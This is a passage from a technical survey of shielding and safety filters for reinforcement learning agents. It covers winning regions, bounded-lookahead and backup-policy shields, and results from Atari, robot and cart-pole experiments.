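The thresholds of 93 and 4 litres come from the worst case over three seconds. An open valve can add 6 litres in that time, which takes the level from 93 to 99, the highest permitted. Once the valve closes, the level can fall by 1 litre per second. From 4 litres it can fall to 1, which is still permitted, but from 3 it can fall to 0, which is not.

These limits apply when the agent opens or closes the valve. A valve that has already been open for three seconds may stay open at 97 litres, because the next second adds at most 2 litres and the agent can then close the valve. At low levels, an open valve can safely stay open for as long as necessary, since the inflow is never smaller than the outflow.

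If the level takes whole values from 1 to 99 litres, the six valve conditions give 594 combinations that are labelled safe. Only nine of them are losing. When the valve has been open for one second, levels 96 to 99 are losing, and when it has been open for two seconds, levels 98 and 99 are. When the valve has been closed for one second, levels 1 and 2 are losing, and when it has been closed for two seconds, only level 1 is. The shield blocks an action only when it could lead into one of these nine states or directly to a violation.

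An example from Alshiekh and colleagues shows which of the three definitions they use. In one state, closing the valve could lead to a violation, but the level might also stay the same, depending on the environment. The shield blocks the action anyway, because a violation is possible under the abstraction.

### The argument for judging by continuations

Alshiekh and colleagues justify their construction by saying that the system has to plan ahead. Their argument rests on four premises:

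1. The shield must prevent violations altogether. Making them rare is not enough.
2. The shield controls only the agent's actions.
3. An action can make harm unavoidable some time before the harm occurs.
4. Nobody can tell in advance which of the continuations that the abstraction permits will occur.

The third premise implies that a shield that intervenes only after the label changes may be too late, and the second implies that it then has no other way to rescue the agent. The first and fourth premises together require the shield to account for every permitted continuation. It must therefore keep the agent out of every state from which the environment can force harm, which are exactly the states outside $W$. Keeping the agent inside $W$ is also sufficient, because the agent always has an action there that keeps it in $W$.

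The second premise is close to a definition of a shield. The third is empirical and depends on the system. It fails for the robot in the maze, which can always step back. The first and fourth are open to dispute. Someone who accepts a small risk rejects the first and will want a definition based on the violation probability. The fourth can be weakened by someone who knows more about the environment than the abstraction contains.

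An example from Cano Córdoba illustrates the fourth premise. The agent takes an action after which the environment can move either to an unsafe state or back to a winning one. The environment makes the harmless move, and the run continues forever without a violation. Cano Córdoba says that a 2017 definition by Könighofer and colleagues would require the shield to permit this run, because no state in it was labelled unsafe. His own definition forbids the action. That seems right, since the shield has to decide before the environment moves, when the safe and unsafe runs are still identical.

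### Two guarantees and their proofs

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield which allows exactly the actions leading into $W$ is correct and interferes as little as possible.

A shield is correct if every trace satisfies the specification and the shield always leaves the agent at least one action. If the game is in a state of $W$, that state survived the deletion algorithm, so for every observation the agent has an action that keeps the game in $W$. The shield can therefore always allow at least one action. Because it allows only actions of this kind, the next state is also in $W$, and the same reasoning applies there. Since $W$ lies inside $F^g$, the specification can fail only after the environment does something the abstraction rules out.

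The proof assumes that the run starts in a winning state. No shield can guarantee safety for a car that starts in $(9,4)$ under gusts.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the same kind of induction for shields that restrict the probabilities with which the agent picks its actions. They call a shield non-blocking if it permits at least one choice at the start and if, whatever an adversary does, every permitted choice leads with probability one to a situation where the shield again permits at least one choice.

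Minimal interference means that the shield blocks only what it must. If the shield blocks an action $a$ after some trajectory, then $a$ leads outside $W$, where the environment can force a violation using only behaviour that the abstraction permits. Alshiekh and colleagues construct an MDP in which, after every action, all the next steps that the abstraction permits are equally likely. This MDP is consistent with everything observed so far, and every permitted finite sequence has a positive probability in it. Because a violation of a safety property takes only finitely many steps, an agent that took $a$ would have a positive probability of violating the specification, no matter what it did afterwards. A shield that has to work in every environment that fits the abstraction must therefore block $a$.

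The result depends on the abstraction. If the wind near the real cliff never blows, a shield built for gusts will still stop the driver from holding speed 4 at 14 cells, although holding that speed would do no harm. The shield is minimal among those that are correct for every environment the model allows, not just the windless one.

Cano Córdoba proves a similar theorem by comparing shields directly. He defines a shield's interference set as the situations in which it rules out an action that the agent might take. A correct shield is minimally correct if, for every agent, its interference set lies inside that of every other correct shield. The shield built from $W$ has this property. Suppose that another correct shield allowed an action leading to a state $s'$ outside $W$. An agent that took this action under that shield would never violate the specification, so its behaviour would amount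 to a winning strategy that passes through $s'$. This would put $s'$ in $W$, which contradicts the assumption.

Every safety property therefore has a single best pre-shield, which Brorholt and colleagues describe as the union of all correct shields because it allows an action if any correct shield does. Other properties may not have a best shield. In Cano Córdoba's counterexample, the agent can do $a$ or $b$ in each step, and the specification requires at least one $a$. If an agent keeps choosing $b$, a correct shield must eventually force an $a$. Some other agent, however, would have chosen $b$ in that step and $a$ in the next without being forced. A shield that waited one step longer would not have interfered with this agent, and the same is true of every later step. The specification is a liveness property with no bad prefix, so intervention never becomes necessary at any particular step.

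### The experiments of 2017

Alshiekh and colleagues tried their shields on problems small enough for a desktop computer to solve the games in seconds. Computing the shield took 2 seconds each for the 9-by-9 grid world with bombs and the driving task, and less than a second for the water tank.

Another experiment used a 15-by-9 grid world, in which a second robot circled the centre and the learner had to visit two coloured regions without hitting it or a wall. Computing the shield took 0.6 seconds. The learner submitted a ranked list of actions to a post-shield, which executed the first safe one, and the learner could update its estimates for several actions at once. Only the learner that ranked three actions and received no penalty for blocked ones found the best path. Learners that proposed a single action, or were penalised whenever the shield corrected them, learned a longer route.

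In the driving task, a car had to circle a block clockwise in an area of 480 by 480 pixels. A neural network with three hidden layers chose among eight headings. The shield had much less information than the network, since its only input was which side of the car had a nearby wall. The shielded car never crashed, and it learned faster than the unshielded one. In the water tank, shielded and unshielded learners both found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones needed significantly less time. In *Seaquest*, the shield prevented all violations of the two rules and did not affect how well the agent learned.

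These results countered the concern at the time that blocking actions would spoil learning. However, they came from simulations in which the designers knew the relevant dynamics. The games were also finite, which is a serious restriction for robots, whose positions and speeds vary continuously.

### Filters that check only the next label

If the game is too large, a designer might try a simpler filter that allows any action whose next state is labelled safe. Suppose the car is in $(10,4)$ in still air and the agent accelerates. The filter allows this because the next state, $(5,5)$, is on the road. From there, accelerating or holding the speed would take the car over the edge, so the filter allows only braking, which leads to $(1,4)$. In that state even braking moves the car 3 cells, which takes it over the edge, so the filter has no action left to allow.

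The mistake happened two steps before the filter ran out of actions. At speed 5 the car needs 11 cells to stop, and it had only 5. A shield that used $W$ would have permitted only braking in $(10,4)$, which leads to $(7,3)$, where the car has more than enough room to stop.

Kim and colleagues regard this as a fundamental problem of most shielding techniques: in some states no action meets all the safety requirements at once, and a default action such as stopping is not always available. They call a shield proper if it can return an acceptable action in every state. Formally, it is a function $\zeta$ that takes the agent's proposed action $a$, an observation $o$ and the shield's memory $h$, and returns an action such that

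$$\varphi(\zeta(a,o,h),\,o,\,h) \text{ holds for all } o \text{ and } h,$$

where $\varphi$ stands for the requirements. They credit Alshiekh and colleagues with proper shields for finite sets of states and actions, and extend the idea to continuous ones. Before anyone uses the shield, a program checks whether the requirements are realizable. If they are not, the designer has to change them.

Kim and colleagues mainly test a simulated robot that finds its way through unknown obstacles with a lidar, a laser distance sensor. One rule forbids collisions. Another forbids repeating an action in the same place within a certain number of steps (the memory), so that the robot does not move back and forth forever. These rules can leave the robot with no permitted action, because a long memory and a coarse division of the actions rule out many actions at once. Kim and colleagues ran 500 tests for each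 of nine settings without checking realizability first. With a memory of 100 steps and the coarsest division, the shield ran out of actions in 336 tests. With the finest division it never did, but the check proved that this setting was unrealizable too, so testing alone would have missed the problem.

When the requirements were realizable, the shield prevented nearly all collisions. Four trained or partly trained policies collided in 1 to 4 per cent of runs without a shield and never with the collision rule in force. A fifth policy, from which Kim and colleagues withheld lidar data, collided in 78 per cent of runs without a shield. The collision rule prevented these collisions too, but the robot often moved back and forth until time ran out and reached its target in only 40 per cent of runs. With the rule against repetition and a shield that chose the safe action closest to the proposed one,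 it reached the target in 69 per cent of runs. About 1 per cent of runs with this setup ended in a collision, which the researchers attribute to obstacles that the lidar beams missed.

Their definition is stricter than that of Alshiekh and colleagues in that it requires an acceptable action for every observation. A shield built from $W$ needs one only in winning states, which the agent never leaves. Taken literally, their definition means that no proper shield exists for the car if the only requirement is to stay on the road, since no action in $(1,4)$ can keep it there. The navigation robot avoids this problem because it has no momentum. It turns and moves by a limited amount in each step and can stay still in the next. For a vehicle with momentum, the designer would have to exclude the losing states from the possible observations, which requires knowing $W$.

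### Viability kernels and invariant sets

Control theorists arrived at the same kind of set by studying continuous systems. A set of states is controlled invariant if, from every state in it, some policy keeps the system in the set forever. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines safety by the largest controlled invariant set that contains no failure state. The paper calls a program that keeps the system inside such a set a safety filter. It distinguishes filters from shields mainly because shields use finite abstractions, whereas filters work on the original system, which is often continuous.

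It matters that the set is the largest, because a smaller controlled invariant set can be too restrictive. For example, the states in which the car is parked on the road form a controlled invariant set, because a parked car can stay where it is. A filter that used this set would be safe but would never let the car move.

The largest set is also called the viability kernel. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) defines it as the set of states from which the system can avoid failure at all times with probability one, and calls the states outside it unviable. *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* (2023) uses the term for systems under disturbances and describes a violation outside the kernel as inevitable. For the car, "inevitable" means inevitable under the worst disturbance. A driver at $(9,4)$, which is outside the kernel, survives if the wind stays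 calm.

In a finite model, avoiding harm with probability one is equivalent to avoiding it whatever the environment does. Any permitted sequence of moves that leads to harm does so after finitely many steps, each with a positive probability, so the whole sequence has a positive probability. Brorholt and colleagues rely on this equivalence when they compute a shield for an MDP. They keep every transition with a positive probability, discard the probabilities and solve the resulting game.

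Repeated deletion also has a counterpart in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which defines $\mathcal{K}_k$ as the set of states from which some policy can maintain safety for the next $k$ transitions. These sets shrink as $k$ grows, and under the paper's assumptions they converge to the largest controlled invariant subset of the currently safe states. For the car, $\mathcal{K}_1$, $\mathcal{K}_2$ and $\mathcal{K}_3$ are the rows of the table above.

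When states are continuous, engineers cannot delete unsafe states one at a time, so they need another way to represent the safe set. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) distinguishes three approaches. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the set explicitly, using a function that assigns a safety value to every state. A control barrier function describes a safe set with a formula, which is then turned into a constraint on the next step. A predictive safety filter checks whether a safe backup trajectory exists from a given state, without computing the whole set.

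### Whether worst-case play is too pessimistic

Gusts are not timed to do the most damage, and a car at speed 4 will usually stop within 7 cells even where they occur. A definition that requires 10 cells therefore blocks many actions that would have turned out well, and critics of safety filters have long argued that such restrictions lower the performance an agent can reach.

Worst-case reasoning sometimes leaves no winning states. Brorholt and colleagues consider a column of ten cars, each of which must keep a distance of more than 0 and less than 200 metres from the car in front. Once a second, each car except the leader chooses an acceleration of $-2$, $0$ or $2$ metres per second squared. If the car behind may do anything, a car in the middle cannot guarantee that it won't be hit from behind. No shield exists for that car, because a crash would bring it to a standstill and it could no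 longer keep its distance from the car in front.

The remedy is to correct the model to reflect that the car behind also has a shield, which prevents it from ramming anyone. When Brorholt and colleagues build this assumption into each car's model of the car behind it, shields exist for all the cars. They remark that human drivers reason in the same way. "Whatever the environment does" covers only what the model allows, and much of the apparent pessimism comes from models that allow too much. A designer with good grounds to exclude a move should exclude it.

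Oh and colleagues answer the complaint about performance with a theorem about what they call a perfect filter, which allows every action that is certain to keep the system in the largest safe set and replaces all others with such an action. If an agent trained with a perfect filter converges to an optimal policy, it achieves the same return as the best policy that never fails, provided the filter stays in place. This is because the filtered behaviour is safe whatever the agent proposes, and the filter never changes the actions of a policy that is already safe, so every such policy remains available to the agent. In tests on Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks, they observed no violations during training, and final performance matched or exceeded that of agents without a filter.

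The theorem compares the filtered agent with the best *safe* policy, so it does not show how much reward an agent could get by accepting a small risk. It also requires the largest safe set. A filter that uses a smaller set, perhaps because the exact one is too hard to compute, may exclude the best safe policy. The theorem covers only the policy at the end of learning and does not guarantee that learning will be quick.

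An agent can plan for the worst case when judging safety without being pessimistic about rewards. Oh and colleagues consider every possible outcome to decide which actions are safe, then use ordinary probabilities to choose the best safe action. Similarly, a driver can assume that gusts are rare and still keep enough distance to stay safe if three come in a row.

The objection is strongest when no accurate model can limit what the environment might do. Suppose gusts of any strength are possible, though strong ones are extremely rare. Then a gust could push a moving car off the cliff from any distance, and the only winning states are those in which the car is standing still or can stop in the current step. The shield would never allow a parked car to start, however far it was from the cliff.

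## Safety checked a few steps ahead or by a known backup policy

The deletion algorithm has to go through every state of the model, which is infeasible for large systems. An Atari 2600 games console has 128 bytes of memory, which alone can take $2^{1024}$ different values. A shield for such a system can still check the agent's current state if its definition of safety can be tested from that state. One definition calls a state safe if the agent can avoid harm for the next $H$ steps. Another calls it safe if a known backup policy leads from it, without harm, into a set of states where the system can stay. The first definition accepts losing states where harm can be delayed beyond $H$ steps, and the second rejects winning states where the backup policy fails but another policy would succeed.

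### Bounded safety

In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) set out to shield neural networks that had already learned to play Atari games. They had no model of the games, but they had an emulator, a program that imitates the console. Their bounded-prescience shield uses it to try out continuations before the agent acts.

The definition behind it concerns policies. A path $\rho$ is a run through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$ in which the agent takes action $a_i$ in state $s_i$, every step has positive probability and the game ends in $s_n$. The labelling function $L_\varphi$ labels each state safe or unsafe under a property $\varphi$, and $S(\rho,\varphi)$ means that every state on the path has the label safe. Let $\varrho(s_0)$ be the set of all paths from $s_0$. A policy $\pi$ is safe if for every state $s_0$

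$$\big(\exists \rho \in \varrho(s_0)\colon S(\rho,\varphi) \land \pi(s_0) = a_0\big) \;\lor\; \big(\forall \rho \in \varrho(s_0)\colon \neg S(\rho,\varphi)\big).$$

The part before $\lor$ is true if some harmless path begins with the action the policy picks, and the part after it is true if no harmless path exists.

For bounded safety, Giacobbe and colleagues replace $\varrho(s_0)$ with $\varrho_H(s_0)$, the paths of length $H$, or shorter if the game ends sooner. They measure length by the number of states, including $s_0$, so a path of length $H$ has $H-1$ actions. However, they also describe the shield as simulating $H$ steps. From here on, $H$ is the number of steps.

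The formula also defines safety for states. A state is $H$-step safe if at least one harmless path of $H$ steps starts there.

### One harmless path, or only harmless paths

Giacobbe and colleagues' formal definition requires only one safe trace, but their introduction describes a stricter test. In that test, the shield enumerates all traces of bounded length from the current state and chooses an action whose traces are all safe.

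The two tests differ even in a deterministic environment. Suppose the car is parked 10 cells from the cliff and the shield looks five steps ahead. If the driver stays put for one step and then accelerates four times, the car covers $1+2+3+4 = 10$ cells and goes over the edge. Staying parked therefore has a harmful trace, and so does accelerating at once. The stricter test permits no action, although a parked car is in no danger. The formal definition allows the driver to stay parked, because the car can stay there for all five steps. This result is better because the agent decides which path it takes, and the shield will check its later actions too.

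When the environment also makes choices, one harmless path is not enough, because it may depend on luck, as does the path on which the car in $(9,4)$ meets no gust. The correct bounded test, like the definition of the winning region, requires the agent to have a strategy that avoids harm whatever the environment does, but only for $H$ steps.

The problem hardly arose in the experiments of Giacobbe and colleagues, because Atari games run deterministically once started, and the researchers varied only the number of idle steps at the beginning. But the standard software for training Atari agents can add randomness during play. With one common option, called sticky actions, the game repeats the agent's previous action with a probability of 25 per cent. A path might then be harmless only if the right actions happened to be repeated.

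### When no harmless path exists

The second part of the formula makes every action acceptable in a state with no harmless path. In $(1,4)$ the car goes over the edge in the next step whatever the driver does, so a policy that accelerates there still counts as bounded safe. Without this part, no policy could satisfy the definition in an environment with such a state, since the formula must hold for every $s_0$. In such a state, the shield of Giacobbe and colleagues hands control back to the original policy.

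A bounded-safe policy can therefore still cause harm, although it never passes up a harmless path of $H$ steps when one exists. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) deals with a similar gap in a proof about shields that tolerate some risk. It calls a state "stuck" when the state is not unsafe but the shield classifies no action there as safe. The proof assumes that stuck states do not occur, because there is no lower bound on safety for actions taken in them and no general bound on the chance of reaching one. For a shield with a short horizon, this assumption excludes the cases in which the horizon was too short.

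### The horizon and the stopping distance

In still air, the car at $(6,4)$ is six cells from the edge and moving at speed 4. Braking takes it to $(3,3)$ and then to $(1,2)$, both on the road, so the state passes a two-step check. The third step takes the car over the edge. It needed at least 7 cells to stop, so going over was already unavoidable at $(6,4)$.

A shield with this horizon can steer the car into that state. From $(10,3)$, which is winning, accelerating leads to $(6,4)$. Both a two-step and a three-step check would allow this, because the path through $(6,4)$, $(3,3)$ and $(1,2)$ is harmless. Detecting the fall requires a four-step lookahead. With the two-step check, the shield makes the driver brake in $(6,4)$, finds no harmless path in $(3,3)$, and then lets the agent take any action.

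A braking car at speed $v$ moves for $v-1$ more steps, so if it is going to fall, it falls within that time. At a top speed of 4, a three-step lookahead is therefore enough to identify every losing state. The shield needs a fourth step to cover the action that leads into such a state.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) turn this observation into a general condition for deterministic environments. They call a state irrecoverable if it is losing but still labelled safe. They assume (Assumption 3.1) that there is a number $H^*$ such that, from any irrecoverable state, every sequence of actions reaches a violation within $H^*$ steps. In their example, a driver is approaching a pedestrian, and the time the car needs to come to a complete stop is an upper limit on the horizon. If the assumption holds and the model is exact, a state that is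 $H^*$-step safe is winning. If the assumption fails, a violation can come arbitrarily long after the mistake, so no fixed horizon is long enough to detect every losing state.

Under the same assumption, Thomas and colleagues calculate how large a penalty has to be before an optimal agent avoids unsafe actions. In their modified environment, an agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there and receives $-C$ in every step. An unsafe action can earn at most the highest reward $r_{\max}$ until harm arrives, while a safe action guarantees at least the lowest reward $r_{\min}$ forever. Comparing the two discounted sums gives

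$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}.$$

(The unsafe action takes one step, so the exponent should strictly be $H^*+1$, which changes little.) With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty of about 0.1 per step is enough if harm follows within 10 steps. If harm can take 500 steps, the penalty must be about 150. The result does not apply to the earlier example of the shortcut that ends in a crash once in a thousand times, because it requires that an unsafe action be certain to end in harm. It also covers only the optimal policy, so the agent can still cause harm while learning.

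When the agent has learned its model from data, predictions become less accurate further ahead, because each one is the input for the next and the errors accumulate. Thomas and colleagues tried horizons of 5 and 10 steps on simulated robots that had to run without falling or hitting their heads, and 10 worked slightly better. Their method reached rewards comparable to those of several model-free methods, with far fewer violations. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) gives another reason to use a finite horizon. When every step carries some risk, the probability of an eventual violation is often one, so an unlimited lookahead would classify every action as unsafe.

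### Five steps ahead in Atari games

Giacobbe and colleagues tested their shield with $H = 5$ on agents trained with the learning algorithms DQN and IQN, and measured them against 43 safety properties for various games. For each property they ran 30 games that differed in the number of idle steps at the start.

With the shield, both agents satisfied all of what the paper calls shallow properties without further training. A property is shallow if, whenever a violation occurs, a safe strategy still existed at most 10 frames earlier. In *Assault*, for example, the player's gun overheats if it fires too often, but the agent can prevent this by holding fire one frame before it would happen. However, the DQN agent violated 26 properties and the IQN agent violated 21 in every run, with or without the shield. One such property, in *Bowling*, forbids missing all the pins. The ball misses hundreds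 of frames after a bad throw, so a five-step lookahead at the time of the throw does not detect the coming violation.

Looking further ahead was not practical because, with $n$ actions in each state, the shield may have to examine up to $n^H$ paths. Atari agents have up to 18 actions, which gives about 1.9 million paths for $H = 5$ and 3.6 trillion for $H = 10$. On average the shield examines far fewer, because it first simulates the agent's own policy, searches for alternatives only if that leads to a violation, and remembers unsafe paths from one step to the next. But the search takes a lot of computation when danger is near and most continuations are harmful.

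*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) replaced exhaustive search in an emulator with latent shielding. The agent learns a world model, a neural network that predicts the consequences of actions in a compressed form, and the shield simulates the agent's policy inside it. According to *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), this extended the horizon to 15 steps and made the shield usable during training, whereas the emulator-based search already needed a lot of computation at 5. Exhaustive methods still scale poorly with the horizon. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023), the shield's logical circuit grows exponentially with the number of steps, and looking two steps ahead instead of one gives the largest improvement.

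*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) adds safety critics, which are networks that estimate how much harm will follow after the simulation ends. The paper's example is a robot in a grid world that can step onto a conveyor belt leading to a vat of acid. With a lookahead of two cells, the robot does not see the acid until the belt is already carrying it there. A critic can learn that the belt itself is dangerous, but only from earlier falls into the acid.

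Goodall and Belardinelli's shield simulates 512 continuations of 15 steps under the agent's current policy and uses the critics to extend the estimate to 30 steps, or two seconds of play. If at least 99 per cent of the continuations look harmless, the agent may act. Otherwise, a second learned policy, trained only to minimise harm, takes over. The number of simulations no longer depends on the number of actions. The shield now estimates whether the agent's own policy will probably avoid harm, so a state can fail the test even though a harmless path exists.

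Over 40 million frames of training, violations fell from 11,726 to 8,579 in *Assault* and from 15,697 to 4,889 in *Seaquest*. The best score rose from 34,753 to 57,504 in *Assault* but fell from 11,400 to 7,040 in *Seaquest*. These figures come from a single training run per game and setting, and the researchers call them preliminary. The remaining violations include those from early training, when the world model, the critics and the backup policy had learned little.

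### Certifying a state with a backup policy

A driver can check whether the car can still stop before the cliff by simulating only braking, because braking is the best response. The second definition applies the same idea, so it requires simulating one path instead of $n^H$.

Engineers used backup controllers long before anyone shielded neural networks. In the Simplex architecture, a design for control software, a more capable but less trustworthy controller runs the system while a simple, well-verified one stands by. A switch gives control to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller could no longer keep it safe. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) calls the general approach runtime assurance. The approach requires both a backup and a condition for switching to it, since an alarm alone does not make the system safe.

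Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, gives a precise version for deterministic systems with known dynamics $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$, where $x_t$ is the state and $u_t$ the action. The designer supplies a backup policy $\pi_{\text{backup}}$ and an invariant set $\mathcal{X}_{\text{inv}}$, in which that policy can keep the system forever without harm. Let $x_0 = x$, and let $x_1, x_2, \dots$ be the states that follow when the backup policy chooses every action. The state $x$ is recoverable if

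$$\text{for some } t \in \{0,\dots,N-1\}\colon\quad x_t \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{inv}} \ \text{ and }\ x_i \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{safe}} \text{ for all } i \le t,$$

where $\mathcal{X}_{\text{safe}}$ contains the states labelled safe and $N$ limits the length of the simulation.

For the car, let the backup policy brake as hard as possible and let $\mathcal{X}_{\text{inv}}$ contain every state in which the car is parked on the road. From $(7,4)$, braking leads through $(4,3)$, $(2,2)$ and $(1,1)$ to $(1,0)$, so the state is recoverable if $N$ is at least 5. From $(6,4)$, the car falls before it stops, so that state is not recoverable for any $N$.

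At each step, model predictive shielding works as follows:

1. Simulate the agent's proposed action to find the next state $x'$.
2. Simulate the backup policy from $x'$ for up to $N$ steps.
3. If $x'$ is recoverable, carry out the agent's action. If not, carry out the backup policy's action in the current state.

The system starts in $\mathcal{X}_{\text{inv}}$ and remains in a recoverable state at every step. The shield accepts the agent's action only if the next state is recoverable. Otherwise, the backup policy moves the system one step along a route already known to lead safely into $\mathcal{X}_{\text{inv}}$, or keeps it there if it has arrived. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the backup policy as "closed" under the recoverable states. All recoverable states are labelled safe, so the system never enters an unsafe state. This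 guarantee has no time limit, even though the shield simulates only a finite number of steps, because the simulation must end in $\mathcal{X}_{\text{inv}}$, where the backup policy can keep the system.

The check takes at most $N$ simulated steps per decision. If time runs out before the check finishes, the shield can treat the state as not recoverable, which is always safe, even if the state is actually recoverable.

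Bastani builds the backup policy from a recovery policy, which tries to bring the robot to a point of rest, and an equilibrium policy, which keeps it there. Without the recovery policy, only the points of rest would be recoverable, and the robot would never move. The recovery policy can itself be a neural network, and nobody has to prove that it works, because the shield simulates it before relying on it. A poor recovery policy makes the robot more cautious but no less safe. The shield returns control to the learned policy as soon as that is safe, even if the robot has only slowed down and not yet come to rest.

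Points of rest are not always stable. In the cart-pole task, where a cart must balance an upright pole, a tiny push makes a motionless pole fall over. Bastani therefore uses a controller that corrects small deviations, and computes a region around the point of rest where this controller provably succeeds. This is hardly a problem for a car, so *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) can treat a state as recoverable if the robot can brake safely to a standstill.

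Other methods make weaker assumptions about the backup policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) assumes only that the backup policy is safe from the starting state with high probability. The shield intervenes when the agent proposes an action that is less safe than following the backup policy. The agent is trained as if each intervention ended the run with a penalty of 1, so it learns to avoid interventions and can eventually run without the shield. Its probability of causing harm then exceeds the backup policy's by at most the error that remains from training. Because this guarantee is relative to the backup policy, it is weak if that policy is unsafe.

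### How the three sets fit together

Let $B$ be the set of states that the backup test certifies, $W$ the winning region, and $S_H$ the set of states from which the agent has a strategy that avoids harm for $H$ steps whatever the environment does. In a deterministic environment, such a strategy amounts to a harmless path of $H$ steps. If all three sets use the same model of the environment, then

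$$B \subseteq W \subseteq S_H.$$

From any state in $B$, the agent can follow the backup policy, which reaches $\mathcal{X}_{\text{inv}}$ without harm and then keeps the system there. This strategy avoids harm forever, so the state is winning, which proves that $B \subseteq W$. (If the environment has choices, the backup test must succeed against all of them.) From any winning state, the agent has a strategy that avoids harm forever. That strategy also avoids harm for the first $H$ steps, so the state is in $S_H$, which proves that $W \subseteq S_H$.

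Both inclusions can be strict, as the car in still air shows at speed 4:

| Test | Smallest distance accepted at speed 4 |
|---|---|
| Harmless path of 1 step | 4 |
| Harmless path of 2 steps | 6 |
| Harmless path of 3 or more steps | 7 |
| Winning region | 7 |
| Braking as backup, $N$ at least 5 | 7 |
| Braking as backup, $N$ at most 4 | no distance is enough |

$S_H$ is the set of states left after $H$ rounds of the deletion algorithm, so it shrinks towards $W$ as $H$ grows. Increasing $N$ enlarges $B$, but only up to the limit set by the backup policy. With $N = 4$, the simulation ends before a car at speed 4 has stopped, so the shield would never let it go faster than 3, however far it is from the cliff. A larger $N$ fixes this. But suppose the road had a turn-off just before the edge. Some states where the car is too fast to stop would then be winning because it could still turn, but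 a backup policy that only brakes could not certify them for any $N$.

Wrongly including a state in $S_H$ can lead to a crash, while leaving a winning state out of $B$ only reduces reward, so a designer who must prevent harm will prefer the backup test. Lookahead can still identify lost states. Any state outside $S_H$ is certainly lost, so if a fault puts the system there, the remaining task is to limit the damage. The two tests cannot determine whether a state in $S_H$ but not in $B$ is winning.

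Strict safety checks can still make an agent much less useful. *Towards Safe World Models* points out that frequent unnecessary stopping does not resolve the conflict between safety and usefulness, and recommends reporting false alarms and task success alongside recoveries.

### A recovery shield for unknown dynamics

Bastani's test needs exact knowledge of $f$. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) removes this requirement. The agent learns the dynamics from its own experience using Gaussian processes, statistical models that give an uncertainty with each prediction. The designer must still provide a linear backup controller and an invariant set for it in advance.

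A state is recoverable in this design if the agent can take its proposed action, hand over to the backup controller and reach the invariant set within $N$ steps without harm. Unlike in Bastani's version, the verdict on a state therefore depends on what the agent intends to do there. Because the system is subject to disturbances and measurement noise, the shield requires this to succeed with a probability of at least $1-\epsilon_t$ at step $t$. It works as follows:

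1. Predict the state after the proposed action, and then after each action of the backup controller, as a mean with an uncertainty around it.
2. Draw an ellipsoid around each mean that is large enough to contain the true state with the required probability.
3. Check that every ellipsoid lies within the safe states and that the last one lies within the invariant set.
4. Carry out the agent's action if the check succeeds, and the backup controller's action otherwise.

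The shield calculates the ellipsoids with formulas, whereas earlier methods estimated such risks by random sampling, which becomes inefficient when the permitted risk is tiny. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the probability of harm over a whole run is at most the sum of the $\epsilon_t$. For example, a 1,000-step run with $\epsilon_t = 10^{-4}$ at every step stays safe with probability at least 0.9. The proof assumes that the learned model's uncertainty estimates are accurate and that the true distribution of states is close to Gaussian.

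In ten simulated tasks, with five runs each, the shielded agent committed safety violations early in training, but none once its models had become accurate. In seven tasks, it earned the highest or joint highest return among the methods that kept a perfect safety record. In the mountain-car task, for example, it scored 91.3, against 85.1 for Bastani's method and 81.2 for the dynamic version. Those two methods had one advantage in the comparison. Goodall and Belardinelli ran them without noise or disturbances, because both assume exact, deterministic dynamics.

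Two other results show the drawbacks of a strict safe set. In a version of cart-pole where the cart should also travel at a target speed, the agent earned a reward of 30.7, while a method that limits harm only on average earned 152 and stayed safe in 98 per cent of cases. In the Hopper task, a one-legged robot whose state consists of 11 numbers has to hop forwards. The shield looked 100 steps ahead and intervened at every step. The robot never fell and collected the full 1,000 points for staying upright, but the learned policy never controlled it. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the quality of the backup controller and the small size of the invariant set, and consider finding large invariant sets for such robots an open problem.

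With uncertain dynamics, the inclusion $B \subseteq W$ no longer holds. A state that the shield certifies with a probability of 0.9999 may still be losing against the worst disturbance, and the certificate may also be wrong because the model is wrong. One remedy, used in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026), is for the shield to propose a larger invariant set from new data but deploy it only after a separate certification step succeeds. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli instead have the agent learn the backup policy alongside the task.

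### Safety and reversibility

A state can also be defined as safe if some backup policy can return the agent from there to where it started. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) base their account of safety on this idea in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. They observe that most theories of exploration assume an ergodic environment, in which some policy leads from any state to any other, so every mistake can eventually be undone. This assumption fails for a helicopter that crashes or a skier who descends into a valley without a lift, since neither can get back.

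Their definition applies to policies. An agent explores with a policy $\pi_o$ from a home state $s_0$ until a random time $T$, when someone recalls it. The policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

$$E_\beta\, E^P_{s_0,\pi_o}\big[\, E^P_{S_T,\pi_r}[B_{s_0}] \,\big] \ge \delta.$$

Here $\beta$ is the agent's belief about the unknown dynamics $P$, $S_T$ is the agent's state when it is recalled, and $B_{s_0}$ is 1 if the agent gets home and 0 otherwise. The formula requires the agent to get home after the recall with probability at least $\delta$. The same return policy has to work for all the dynamics the agent considers possible, so a way back does not help if the agent does not know whether it is up or left.

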